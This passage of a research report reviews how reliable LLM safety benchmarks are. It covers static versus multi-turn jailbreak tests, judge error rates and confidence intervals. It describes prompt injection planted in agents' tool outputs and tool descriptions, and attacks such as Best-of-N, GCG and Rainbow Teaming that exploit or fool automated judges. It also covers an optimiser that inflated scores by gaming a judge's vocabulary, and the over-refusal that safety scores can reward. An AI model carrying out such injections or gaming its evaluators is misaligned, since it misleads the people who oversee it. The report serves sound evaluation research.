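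The check has other weaknesses. HELM has no moderation tests, so the check cannot show whether such tests are the problem. HELM's refusal average also seems to include XSTest, which measures over-refusal and had a tau of −0.511 with the new test. In two of the ten matches, HELM scored a different model from the one SSP-Bench tested (Gemini 3 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Haiku).

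Shared authorship could bias the comparison in either direction. Deniz and colleagues are criticising their own leaderboard, which gives them some reason not to exaggerate its faults, but those faults are also the main argument for their new benchmark.

The new ranking also has limitations. Deniz and colleagues chose prompts on which a panel of older Gemma, Llama and Qwen models disagreed, so the test magnifies the differences between those models. It may also be unusually hard for models closely related to those on the panel. Llama 3.3 70B came last, and the panel included earlier Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. But Qwen 3.5 did very well even though Qwen 2.5 was on the panel, so being related to a panel model doesn't always lead to a poor result.

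A model that refused everything would score 100% on the new safety test. Models that scored higher on it also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.836. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, scored 99.3% on safety but answered only 67.8% of the harmless requests. So a model that rises in the new ranking may simply be more cautious about everything.

The scores also contain an unexplained discrepancy. GPT-4o has a safety rate of 68.0% in the main results but 42.0% in a table that compares judges, and Gemma 3 27B has 85.5% in the main results but 13.5% in that table.

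Finally, each edition of SSP-Bench is itself a fixed test, so the tau of 0.670 measures agreement between old and new sets of fixed prompts. It suggests that static refusal tests have some use on unseen prompts, but it is not evidence about persistent attackers.

### Single prompts and conversations at Cisco

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) comes closer to testing such attackers. It compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts, and together the models faced 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt from turn to turn.

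The attack success rate (ASR) rose by as much as 55.25 points in the conversations and fell by as much as 34.74. The text of the report contains enough information to recover both rates for nine of the models:

| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
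| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Amazon's three Nova models did much worse on the static test than on the dynamic one. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest ASR of all 15 models in conversations, but it failed on about a third of the single prompts. GPT-5.4 did better than Nova 2 Lite on the single prompts and worse in conversations, so a choice between them would depend on which test was used.

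Tau between the two columns is about 0.28, because 13 of the 36 pairs change order. Eleven of those 13 pairs include a Nova model, and without the three Nova models tau is 0.73 (own arithmetic). The nine models are also not representative, since the text mostly gives both rates for models with large gaps. The other four Claude models had low rates on both tests, at most 3.64% for single prompts and between 12.97% and 16.20% in conversations. Adding them would raise tau to between 0.31 and 0.54, depending on their exact single-prompt rates, which the text does not give (own arithmetic).

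The two tests used different material, so the Nova results do not show that conversation makes these models safer. Cisco's team chose the single prompts partly for their high success rates, and many follow set templates. The Nova models may be weak against some of those templates. To isolate the effect of conversation, a tester would have to start both tests from the same harmful goals.

The two rates also count different things, because the conversation rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, and a conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If each attack on Nova 2 Lite had an independent 7.89% chance of success, about 33% of its conversations would contain at least one success, close to its 34.05% rate for single prompts (own arithmetic). Counting conversations with at least one successful attack, rather than individual successful attacks, might therefore remove much of the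 gap for this model.

Attacks within a conversation are not independent, since a model that has given in once may well do so again a few turns later. Each model faced about 466 attacks, but these came from only about 97 conversations. For GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.9 points if every attack counts as a separate observation, and about 8.6 points if each conversation effectively counts as one (own arithmetic). Conley and Chang calculate their intervals from the number of attacks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report. With that uncertainty, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 could easily swap places, but Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite could not.

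Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that developers' usual safety tests are inadequate. Not all the results help that argument, since three models did much better in the conversations. But the labels came from Cisco's own process, and Conley and Chang did not recheck them or report how often judges agreed.

### Moving or rewriting the same attack

Rankings can change just as much between two static tests. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that use tools such as email or online banking. An agent reads a description of each tool before choosing one and reads the tool's output after using it, and an attacker may be able to plant instructions in either place. The researchers put identical malicious text in one place or the other and kept the tasks, the goals and the automatic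 check for success unchanged.

Some models were far more vulnerable to one route than the other. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through tool outputs and 6.8% through descriptions. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 8.8% and 74.6%. Among the 78 possible pairs of the 13 models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two routes, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.10. The share of pairs that changed order was between 38.5% and 57.7% in each of the banking, Slack, travel and workspace task groups.

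One or two unusual models explain less of this result than they did in the other comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 had the largest increases when the attack moved to the descriptions. Without them, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs still change order, or 35% (own arithmetic).

Each rate for a model in one group of tasks comes from only 25 to 144 trials, so some reversals are probably noise. The inversion rate was highest in the workspace tasks, where attacks through outputs succeeded only 10.2% of the time on average and several models were nearly tied. But each model's greater vulnerability to one route is too consistent to be mostly chance. When Sakib and colleagues identified the more dangerous route for each model from three groups of tasks, the same route was more dangerous in the fourth 76.9% of the time. A bigger limitation is that nearly all the results come from one attack text,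 and another might produce a different order.

Testers who want a single ranking could use each model's worse result from the two routes. That ranking orders 19.2% of model pairs differently from a ranking based on tool outputs alone.

Attack quality matters as well as location. Bazinska and colleagues collected attacks through a game in which players saw feedback and revised their attempts. The players produced 194,331 different attacks on seven models. The researchers retried the 10,935 successful ones on all seven models and kept the 210 with the highest average scores. They therefore ranked other models using a static set of attacks that people had originally written adaptively.

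Freezing the attacks did not seem to penalise the models that the players had faced. The ranking did not change when Bazinska and colleagues left out the attacks written against each of those models. In the replay experiment by Jain and colleagues, by contrast, successful prompts worked far less often on other models. The results probably differ because Bazinska and colleagues chose their 210 attacks for working on several models.

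Rewriting the attacks changed the ranking more than using new scenarios did. The rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.75 for new scenarios, but 0.57 for the original scenarios with rewritten attacks, which were weaker than the original attacks. Both figures are Spearman's rho, which is usually higher than Kendall's tau for the same rankings, so the agreement is weaker than it may look beside the taus from the other studies.

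### Separating the causes

Models may change order because the tests measure different things, which is the construct problem. The best evidence for this is the refusal-only result from SSP-Bench, where removing two tests from the static average raised agreement while the new prompts stayed the same. Cisco's comparison may have the same problem, since its two tests start from different goals.

An older hypothesis is that static tests measure general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capabilities and with the computation used to train them. According to Conley and Chang's summary, this was true of tests of resistance to static attacks but much less so for dynamic attacks. If so, a static ranking would partly be a ranking by capability, and a dynamic test would produce a different order even without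 measurement error.

The newer evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the benchmark by Bazinska and colleagues, more capable models generally resisted the fixed attacks better, although the two most capable came only 8th and 14th. Capability can't explain the static order in SSP-Bench, because a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters scores 93.3% on the leaderboard and Gemini 3 Flash scores 93.1%. None of these recent studies compares static scores, dynamic scores and capability for the same set of models, which a proper test of the explanation would require.

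When a static test is saturated, tiny differences decide the models' ranks, so a dynamic test can reorder them. In the main SSP-Bench results, 39 of the 91 model pairs change order, but only 9 of those were near-ties, less than one point apart on the leaderboard (own arithmetic). Saturation probably had a larger indirect effect, because the refusal scores were so close together that the moderation tests could dominate the average.

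The type of attack can change the order of the models even when the goals and the budget stay the same. He and colleagues tested five models with random rewording and with an adaptive tree search at equal budgets, and three of the ten model pairs changed order between the two attacks (own count). This shows that such reversals happen, but five models are too few to show how common they are. Sakib and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the form of an attack matters, although their attacks did not adapt.

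Adaptive tests also make models harder to compare, because each model may face prompts of different strength. In *GuardVal*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which an attacker model keeps revising its prompts for the model under test, and a separate step pushes it to try something new when the revisions become repetitive. They point out that different dynamic test sets can't rank two models with certainty, since one set may be harder. They therefore want a score that corrects for the difficulty of the test and measures how well each model attacks as well as how well it defends. Using the same attacker and budget for every model would remove part of this problem, but the attacker could still be better at finding one model's weaknesses than another's.

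The remaining explanation is noise. For SSP-Bench, tau between editions of the new safety test was 0.932, so randomness in the new prompts cannot explain a value near zero. The leaderboard has no matching figure. The refusal tests would need a repeatability of at least 0.48 to have a true tau of 0.670 with the new test, given the square-root limit on expected agreement (own arithmetic). This minimum is low, so noise in the leaderboard could still explain part of the disagreement that remains after removing the moderation tests. Conley and Chang give no repeatability figure for either of their tests and warn that the order of the models could shift in another run.

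## How much does the judge affect scores and rankings?

Changing the judge can move a model's score by tens of percentage points even when the responses stay the same. It usually affects the ranking much less, because a strict judge tends to be strict with all the models. The ranking is more likely to change when models have similar scores, or when the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's. Adaptive attacks make such uneven mistakes more likely.

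### How judge errors enter a score

A judge can miss a harmful response or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. With one response per request, the expected score is

observed ASR = sensitivity × true ASR + false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can give two equally safe models different scores even when it is equally accurate on both. In their example, half of each model's responses are harmful and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the observed ASRs are 46% and 60%. The error rates below produce those figures (our calculation).

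| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Observed ASR | 46% | 60% |

For example, Model B might use a lot of technical vocabulary in both harmful and harmless responses, making the judge more likely to flag either kind. This does not show up in the judge's accuracy, because its extra false alarms on B are balanced by fewer misses.

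When the true ASR is low, the judge's false positives distort the observed ASR far more than its false negatives do. A model that never gives a harmful response has an observed ASR equal to the judge's false-positive rate. If 2% of responses are harmful, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate will produce an observed ASR of 6.7% (own arithmetic).

Some judges make more mistakes on particular models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mislabelled a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that language models used as judges favour their own output.

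Judges can overcount or undercount harmful responses. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), a judge labeled 41.2% of 194 responses dangerous, while human annotators labeled 13.4% dangerous. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses, but 13 of its 14 mistakes were harmful responses that it rated safe.

### Why attacks make judging harder

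Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary refusals and ordinary harmful answers, but an attack can produce responses that look like neither. According to Zhang's summary of *Know Thy Judge* (2025), even small changes in the style of a response increased the share of harmful responses that judges missed, by up to 24 percentage points.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of safety questions in Chinese, compared seven judges with reference labels before and after transforming the questions. Disagreement rose in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and harm category. For the two transformations that drew the most unsafe responses, the judges caught only 0.67% to 13.81% of those responses under one and 1.33% to 26.43% under the other. An attack success rate based on these judges would therefore make the two most effective transformations look weak.

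Not every change of form has this effect. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) checked a judge against human labels on 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mix of the two. Agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) and stable across the three forms.

The largest human check of how judges score responses from attacked models is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and scored the responses with a judge called StrongREJECT. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that the judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper's text gives 78% for this group, apparently by mistake, since it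 also reports that most responses had low harm ratings.) The bar for a human label of "harmful" was fairly low, because partial compliance counted even if the instructions would not have worked.

A fairly good judge can still be wrong about most of the responses it flags if few responses are harmful. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, used up to 10,000 attempts per request, and most attempts fail. If 0.1% of responses are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones, only about 8% of the flagged responses will be harmful (own arithmetic).

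The researchers also tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful. The judges were right on little more than half, which explains the paper's title. Their accuracy on a whole test could be much higher, because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response in the sample, and the sample left out the plain refusals that make up most of a test. A judge that was right on half of the flagged responses and 99% of the others would have an overall accuracy of about 97% if 5% of responses were flagged (own arithmetic). The ASR could still be badly wrong, since it depends on the flagged responses. The study also can't show how much harm the judges missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged responses.

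### Attacks that find the judge's mistakes

An attack that keeps trying until a judge reports success can succeed with a harmless response that the judge misclassifies. Best-of-N makes many attempts, which gives it many chances to find such a response. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N had the highest ASR according to the judge, but the lowest after each attack's ASR was multiplied by the share of its flagged responses that were truly harmful.

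That correction is crude because it doesn't account for harmful responses the judge missed, and because a request with several flagged responses may have a real success among them even if the first is a false alarm. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. If 22% of flagged responses were harmful, ten independent ones would include at least one real success 92% of the time (own arithmetic). But flagged responses to the same request are unlikely to be independent, since a judge that misclassifies a model's refusal once will probably do so again, so someone still has to read them.

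Other attacks use the judge's score to guide the search. GCG searches for a string of text that makes the target more likely to comply, and a variant called GCG-REINFORCE adds feedback from a judge. The researchers tested another judge, JailJudge, on responses that these attacks drew from Llama 3.1 8B. Given a random pair of one harmful and one harmless response, JailJudge scored the harmful one higher about 64% of the time with GCG and 48% of the time with GCG-REINFORCE, which is no better than guessing.

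*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the same problem in Rainbow Teaming, an automated attack system. The first version used a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, to decide which attack prompts to keep and develop. The system found prompts that fooled the reward model instead of prompts that broke the target. The developers then switched to a judge that compares responses with each other, which proved harder to fool.

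Optimising against a judge can produce large false gains. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which is about self-improving agents rather than safety attacks, an optimiser raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by filling its explanations with the judge's preferred vocabulary, without making them any better.

One precaution is to use one judge during the attack and a different one for the final score. Chouldechova and colleagues compared this with using the same judge for both, in an attack that generates many responses under different decoding settings and keeps the best one. Using a separate judge to pick the best response lowered the ASR only modestly. This is mildly reassuring, although the two judge models had the same kind of training and probably share some mistakes.

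### Same responses, different judges

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept the responses fixed and changed only the judge. They used Garak, an open-source program that runs a large collection of attacks and mostly judges success by simple rules, such as whether certain phrases appear. They compared Garak's judges with Grok 4.1 on about 23,000 responses from three models. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those.

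Erez and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 as a referee for those 22 categories. Measured against its labels, Garak's judges were 72% accurate and Grok was 89% accurate, although Garak's judges were more accurate in four categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of 200 labels made by the paper's first author, so these accuracy figures are approximate.

They also report that an ASR could be off by as much as 33 percentage points in either direction. They get this range by adding and subtracting the judge's full error rate, which assumes that all its mistakes shift the ASR in the same direction. Misses and false alarms partly offset each other, so the actual error will usually be smaller.

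The wording of a judge's instructions can greatly affect scores. Zhang compared 12 judge prompts that used the same definition of harm, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Much of the variation came from rephrasing alone. Copyright requests, a quarter of the test, account for at least 9 of the 12 percentage points by which the six-model average varied, by this report's calculation. Larsen also found a single model's answers least stable on these requests, probably because it is often unclear whether a paraphrase of a protected text is a violation.

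The ranking changed much less than the scores. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under all 12 wordings, and MiniMax M2 was the safest or tied for safest. The models in between sometimes changed places. Zhang has no human labels, so the results don't show which wording is best. Sonnet was also one of the six models being judged.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the effect of the scoring method, which includes the judge, its instructions and the threshold for "unsafe", with the effect of the prompts. They scored the responses to each of five safety benchmarks' prompts with all five scoring methods. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 points across scoring methods and 9.9 points across prompt sets. But the scoring method mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

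One of the five judging methods rated almost any answer unsafe. On its own benchmark's prompts, its unsafe rate was 97.4%, compared with 12% to 45% for the other four. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their rankings because it barely separated the models. Across the remaining 20 combinations of prompts and judging methods, the middle ranks changed most, and the three least stable models were all fine-tuned for finance or medicine. These changes in rank reflect the prompts as well as the judges.

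Deniz and colleagues offer the best evidence that a ranking can stay largely the same when the judge changes. They rescored every response in the SSP-Bench safety test with a second judge, LlamaGuard 4. The average safety rate rose from 75.1% to 96.0%, but Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.865. The table also includes Zhang's results, including those from a further experiment that divided the 12 wordings among three judge models.

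| What changed | Models ranked | Largest change in one model's score | Tau between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only (Zhang) | 6 | 24.2 points | 0.89 on average |
| Wording and judge model (Zhang) | 6 | 25.0 points | 0.74 on average |
| Judge model (Deniz and colleagues) | 20 | 61.9 points | 0.865 |

A tau of 0.865 means that the two judges ordered about 13 of the 190 pairs of models differently. Deniz and colleagues conclude that their rankings are independent of the judge. That is fair for large differences between models, but whether a model meets a pass mark can depend on the judge. If a regulator required a safety rate of 95%, 8 of the 20 models would pass under the first judge and 15 under the second (own count).

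Agreement between judges also doesn't show that either is right. LlamaGuard 4 has no category for some of the harms in the test, such as manipulation and harassment, so it was bound to miss some of them. The human study for SSP-Bench checked whether the prompts were harmful, not whether the judges labelled the responses correctly. The first judge's rates in this check also conflict with the main results for GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B.

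### When a shared judge's errors cancel

Using the same judge for every model is enough to preserve their order only if the judge has the same two error rates on each of them. In that case,

observed gap = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true gap

If a judge has the same error rates on two models, the false alarms common to both cancel out in the comparison, and the models are ranked in the correct order as long as the judge's sensitivity exceeds its false-positive rate. However, the measured gap is smaller than the true one. With 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7, so a test needs more prompts to detect it.

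Small differences in a judge's error rates between two fairly safe models can reverse their order. Suppose the true ASRs are 4% and 6% and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both. If its false-positive rate is 7% on the safer model and 5% on the other, the observed ASRs are 10.3% and 10.1%, and the safer model looks slightly worse (own arithmetic). A two-point difference in the false-positive rate could not reverse a true gap of 20 points.

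Simulations with random errors can understate how much the judge affects rankings. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped labels at about the rate at which judges disagreed, and repeated this 1,000 times. The rankings hardly changed, with a mean Spearman's rho between 0.933 and 0.975. But random flips affect all models in much the same way, and the paper notes that the result does not rule out systematic bias.

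Erez and colleagues found that, across three models, their judge's error rate depended more on the type of attack than on the model. This gives some reason to expect the judge's errors to cancel when models face the same attack. Equal error rates don't guarantee this, however, because the mix of misses and false alarms can still differ, as in the example of models A and B. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested whether changing style but not content can reorder models, but could not confirm any effect because the ranking was already too unstable under different judges and different samples.

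The judge's errors are least likely to cancel out in a comparison of static and dynamic scores for the same model. The attack changes the form of the responses, so the judge's error rates probably differ between the two tests. The dynamic test also usually counts a request as a success if the judge flags any of many responses, and each extra response is another chance for a false alarm. Comparing two models under the same attack and budget avoids much of this problem.

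### What human labels can repair

If people label some of the responses that the judge has scored, a tester can estimate the judge's two error rates and solve the formula for the true ASR:

corrected ASR = (observed ASR − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For models A and B, this gives (46 − 16)/60 and (60 − 30)/60, or 50% for both. The correction has to use each model's own error rates. Using the two models' average rates, 83% and 23%, would give corrected ASRs of 38% and 62% and widen the false gap from 14 points to 23 (own arithmetic).

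*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. This uncertainty can be large. Suppose a judge flags 10% of 500 responses, and human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses put its sensitivity at 90% and its false-positive rate at 5%. The corrected ASR is 5.9%, plus or minus about 6 points. If the error rates were known exactly, the margin would be about 3 points (own arithmetic).

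When few responses are harmful, it helps to use most of the labels on harmless ones. Under the rule Lee and colleagues propose, the best ratio in this example is about six harmless responses to one harmful response, which narrows the margin to about 5 points (own arithmetic).

The method still works if harmful responses are more common in the labelled set than in the test, but it assumes that the judge's error rates on harmful and on harmless responses are the same in both. Labels from a static test therefore can't safely correct scores from a dynamic one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a similar failure. Developers tuned a judge to 80% agreement with people on 15 code directories, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack, which requires labelling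 responses from each.

The labelled sample must also include responses that the judge passed as safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* had people check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, and they found that 13 of the unflagged ones were harmful. The paper describes its harmful-response rates as mild underestimates, but if the share of harmful responses among unflagged ones were always 13%, a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 22% (own arithmetic). The share is probably lower for safer models, which is another reason to check each model separately.

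Sometimes it is better to drop the judge and estimate the ASR directly from the human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than people labelling the same number of randomly chosen responses. By my calculation from their formula, at a true ASR of 5% the judge would have to be about 96% accurate on both harmful and harmless responses. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat direct human labelling.

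Human labels contain mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these mistakes carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. A tester can correct for them if the human error rates are known and the judge's mistakes are independent of the annotators'. That independence is doubtful for ambiguous responses, which are hard for both people and judges to label.

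Adding more judges is not a reliable substitute for human review. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a label that people rejected. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, but also changed which harms the test covered.

Correction also requires an agreed definition of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud (average rho 0.842) but not on privacy (0.290). Some of the scoring methods penalise any substantive explanation of how to obtain private information, while others penalise only usable instructions. Collecting more labels won't resolve that disagreement until the tester decides which of the two the score should measure.

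## How precise is a safety score from a small test?

A safety score is usually uncertain by several percentage points when it comes from 100 prompts, and by nearly 20 points when it comes from the two dozen questions in a late adaptive round. The uncertainty is larger if many prompts are variants of one another, or if the attacker would find different weaknesses in another run.

### The usual error bar

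Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from a large population and scores one response to each. The standard error of the attack success rate is then

SE = √[ASR × (1 − ASR) / n]

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If 14 of 200 responses are unsafe, the ASR is 7%, the standard error is 1.8 points and the interval runs from 3.5% to 10.5% (own arithmetic). Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

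Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beneath every score. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that safety papers rarely do this. They say jailbreak datasets usually have 100 to 500 prompts, and cite papers that used only 40, 50 or 100. Even a fairly efficient attack such as PAIR can need 60 responses each from the target, the attacker and the judge for a single prompt, which is one reason the datasets are small. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the success rate.

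### Scores near 0% and 100%

The formula estimates the noise from the observed ASR, which works badly for very safe models. If a model passes every prompt, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the tester had proved the model perfectly safe. With one to three failures in 100 prompts, the lower end of the interval falls below zero (own arithmetic).

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true scores drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, and the interval does much worse near either end. If a model's true attack success rate is 1%, a test of 100 prompts finds no failures 37% of the time, which gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The interval therefore contains the true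 rate in only 63% of tests (own arithmetic). Bootstrapping has the same flaw, because resampling 100 passes always gives 100 passes.

The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself. With p̂ as the observed rate and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

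If a model fails none of 100 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for its true failure rate is 0% to 3.7%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all true failure rates as equally likely, which gives nearly the same range here. The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is safer than another. If one model fails 3 of 100 prompts and another fails 1 of a separate 100, the probability that the second is safer is about 81% (own arithmetic).

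Miller prefers the usual interval but assumes a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues don't say how many questions it needs to be reliable. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests, which seems reason enough to use them for tests of any size.

### When a model never fails

If the true ASR is p, the chance of no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

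(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. A model that passes 300 prompts without a failure probably has a true ASR below 1%, and showing that the ASR is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts. The bound for 100 prompts is 3.0%, lower than Wilson's 3.7%, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

| Independent prompts | Upper bound after no failures | 95% Wilson interval when the ASR is 10% |
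|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 4.0% to 23.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 7.7% to 12.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8.3% to 12.0% |

The rule also assumes that the judge detects every harmful response. If it detects only half of them, the bound on the true ASR doubles to 6/n.

Splitting a large test into categories can leave very few attacks in each. In Cisco's grid of conversation results by model and type of harm, most cells contain only five attacks, so their percentages move in steps of 20 percentage points. A model that resisted all five could still have a true ASR of up to 45% in that category (own arithmetic). Conley and Chang tell readers to treat these cells as suggestions for further testing.

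### The last round of AgenticEval

AgenticEval's final safety rates also come from small samples. Wang and colleagues do not state how many questions each model was asked in the last round on the EU AI Act, but judging by the percentages, it was 22 for GPT-5, 24 for GPT-5-chat-latest and 27 for each of the other nine models.

| Model | Safety rate | Implied count | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
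|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.04% | 10 of 27 | 19% to 55% | 22% to 56% |
| GPT-5 | 36.36% | 8 of 22 | 16% to 56% | 20% to 57% |
| GPT-5-chat-latest | 16.67% | 4 of 24 | 2% to 32% | 7% to 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.70% | 1 of 27 | −3% to 11% | 1% to 18% |

The counts and intervals are this report's own calculations. The published version of July 2026 repeats GPT-5's 36.36% but does not give the number of questions in that round. On the conference's checklist, Wang and colleagues said they had reported the number of examples and descriptive statistics such as error bars. The section they cite for the number of examples does not give the number of questions, and the results tables have no error bars.

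Chance is unlikely to explain all of the 36-point fall in GPT-5's score, but the samples are too small to show the size of the fall precisely. If the first round had 160 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 54 points (calculated for this report by combining the two Wilson intervals). A fall of 15 points would lead to a quite different view of static testing than a fall of 50.

Comparisons between models in the last round are weaker. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than GPT-5-chat-latest, but the interval for that gap is −6 to 43 points (own arithmetic). One more failure would have lowered GPT-5's score by 4.5 points and put it clearly behind Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of almost level with it.

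### Telling 97% from 99%

Two good models may differ by only a couple of points, and a small test will usually miss a difference of that size. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference δ. With one response per prompt, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the test detects a real difference of size δ four times out of five.

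Suppose two models have true safety rates of 97% and 99% and answer separate sets of prompts. V is then 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.039, and δ is 0.02. Detecting the difference takes about 765 prompts per model, of which the first model would fail about 23 and the second about 8. With only 100 prompts each, the chance of detecting it is less than one in five (own arithmetic).

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce this number a good deal. A prompt that both models pass or both fail does not help to separate them, so only the disagreements add noise. If b is the share of prompts on which only the first model fails, and c the share on which only the second fails, then

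V = b + c − (b − c)²

The saving depends on how much the failures overlap (own arithmetic):

| Failures of the safer model that the other model shares | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Only as many as chance would produce | 765 |
| Half | 580 |
| All | 385 |

In the last case, the two models would get different labels on only about eight of the 385 prompts. An exact version of McNemar's test, the method that OpenAI's system card uses, can't give a significant result with fewer than six such prompts, even if they all favour the same model.

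Miller calls pairing a "free" gain in precision, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. An adaptive test can get some of this gain if every model starts from the same harmful goals, although chance variation in the attacks will make the failures overlap less. Pairing isn't possible in the late rounds of AgenticEval, since each model gets its own questions.

In another example, Miller finds that detecting a three-point difference on a test with widely spread scores takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. SSP-Bench's safety test meets this standard with 1,768 prompts, but the sets that Beyer and colleagues list have only 40 to 159.

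### More prompts or more tries

A tester who cannot write more prompts can still collect more answers to each one. Miller separates the variance of a score into a part due to the choice of prompts and a part due to randomness in the answers. With K answers to each of n prompts,

variance of the score = (V_prompts + V_answers / K) / n

Extra tries reduce only the second part. In the discussion of repeated attempts, imaginary model A had a 2% chance of failing on each prompt, while imaginary model B always failed on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. On 100 prompts, going from one try per prompt to ten would cut the standard error of A's average ASR per attempt from 1.4 percentage points to 0.4. B's would stay at 2.2 points, because each prompt gives the same result every time (own arithmetic). Treating B's 1,000 answers as independent results would therefore make its score look about three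 times as precise as it is. Real models are somewhere between A and B.

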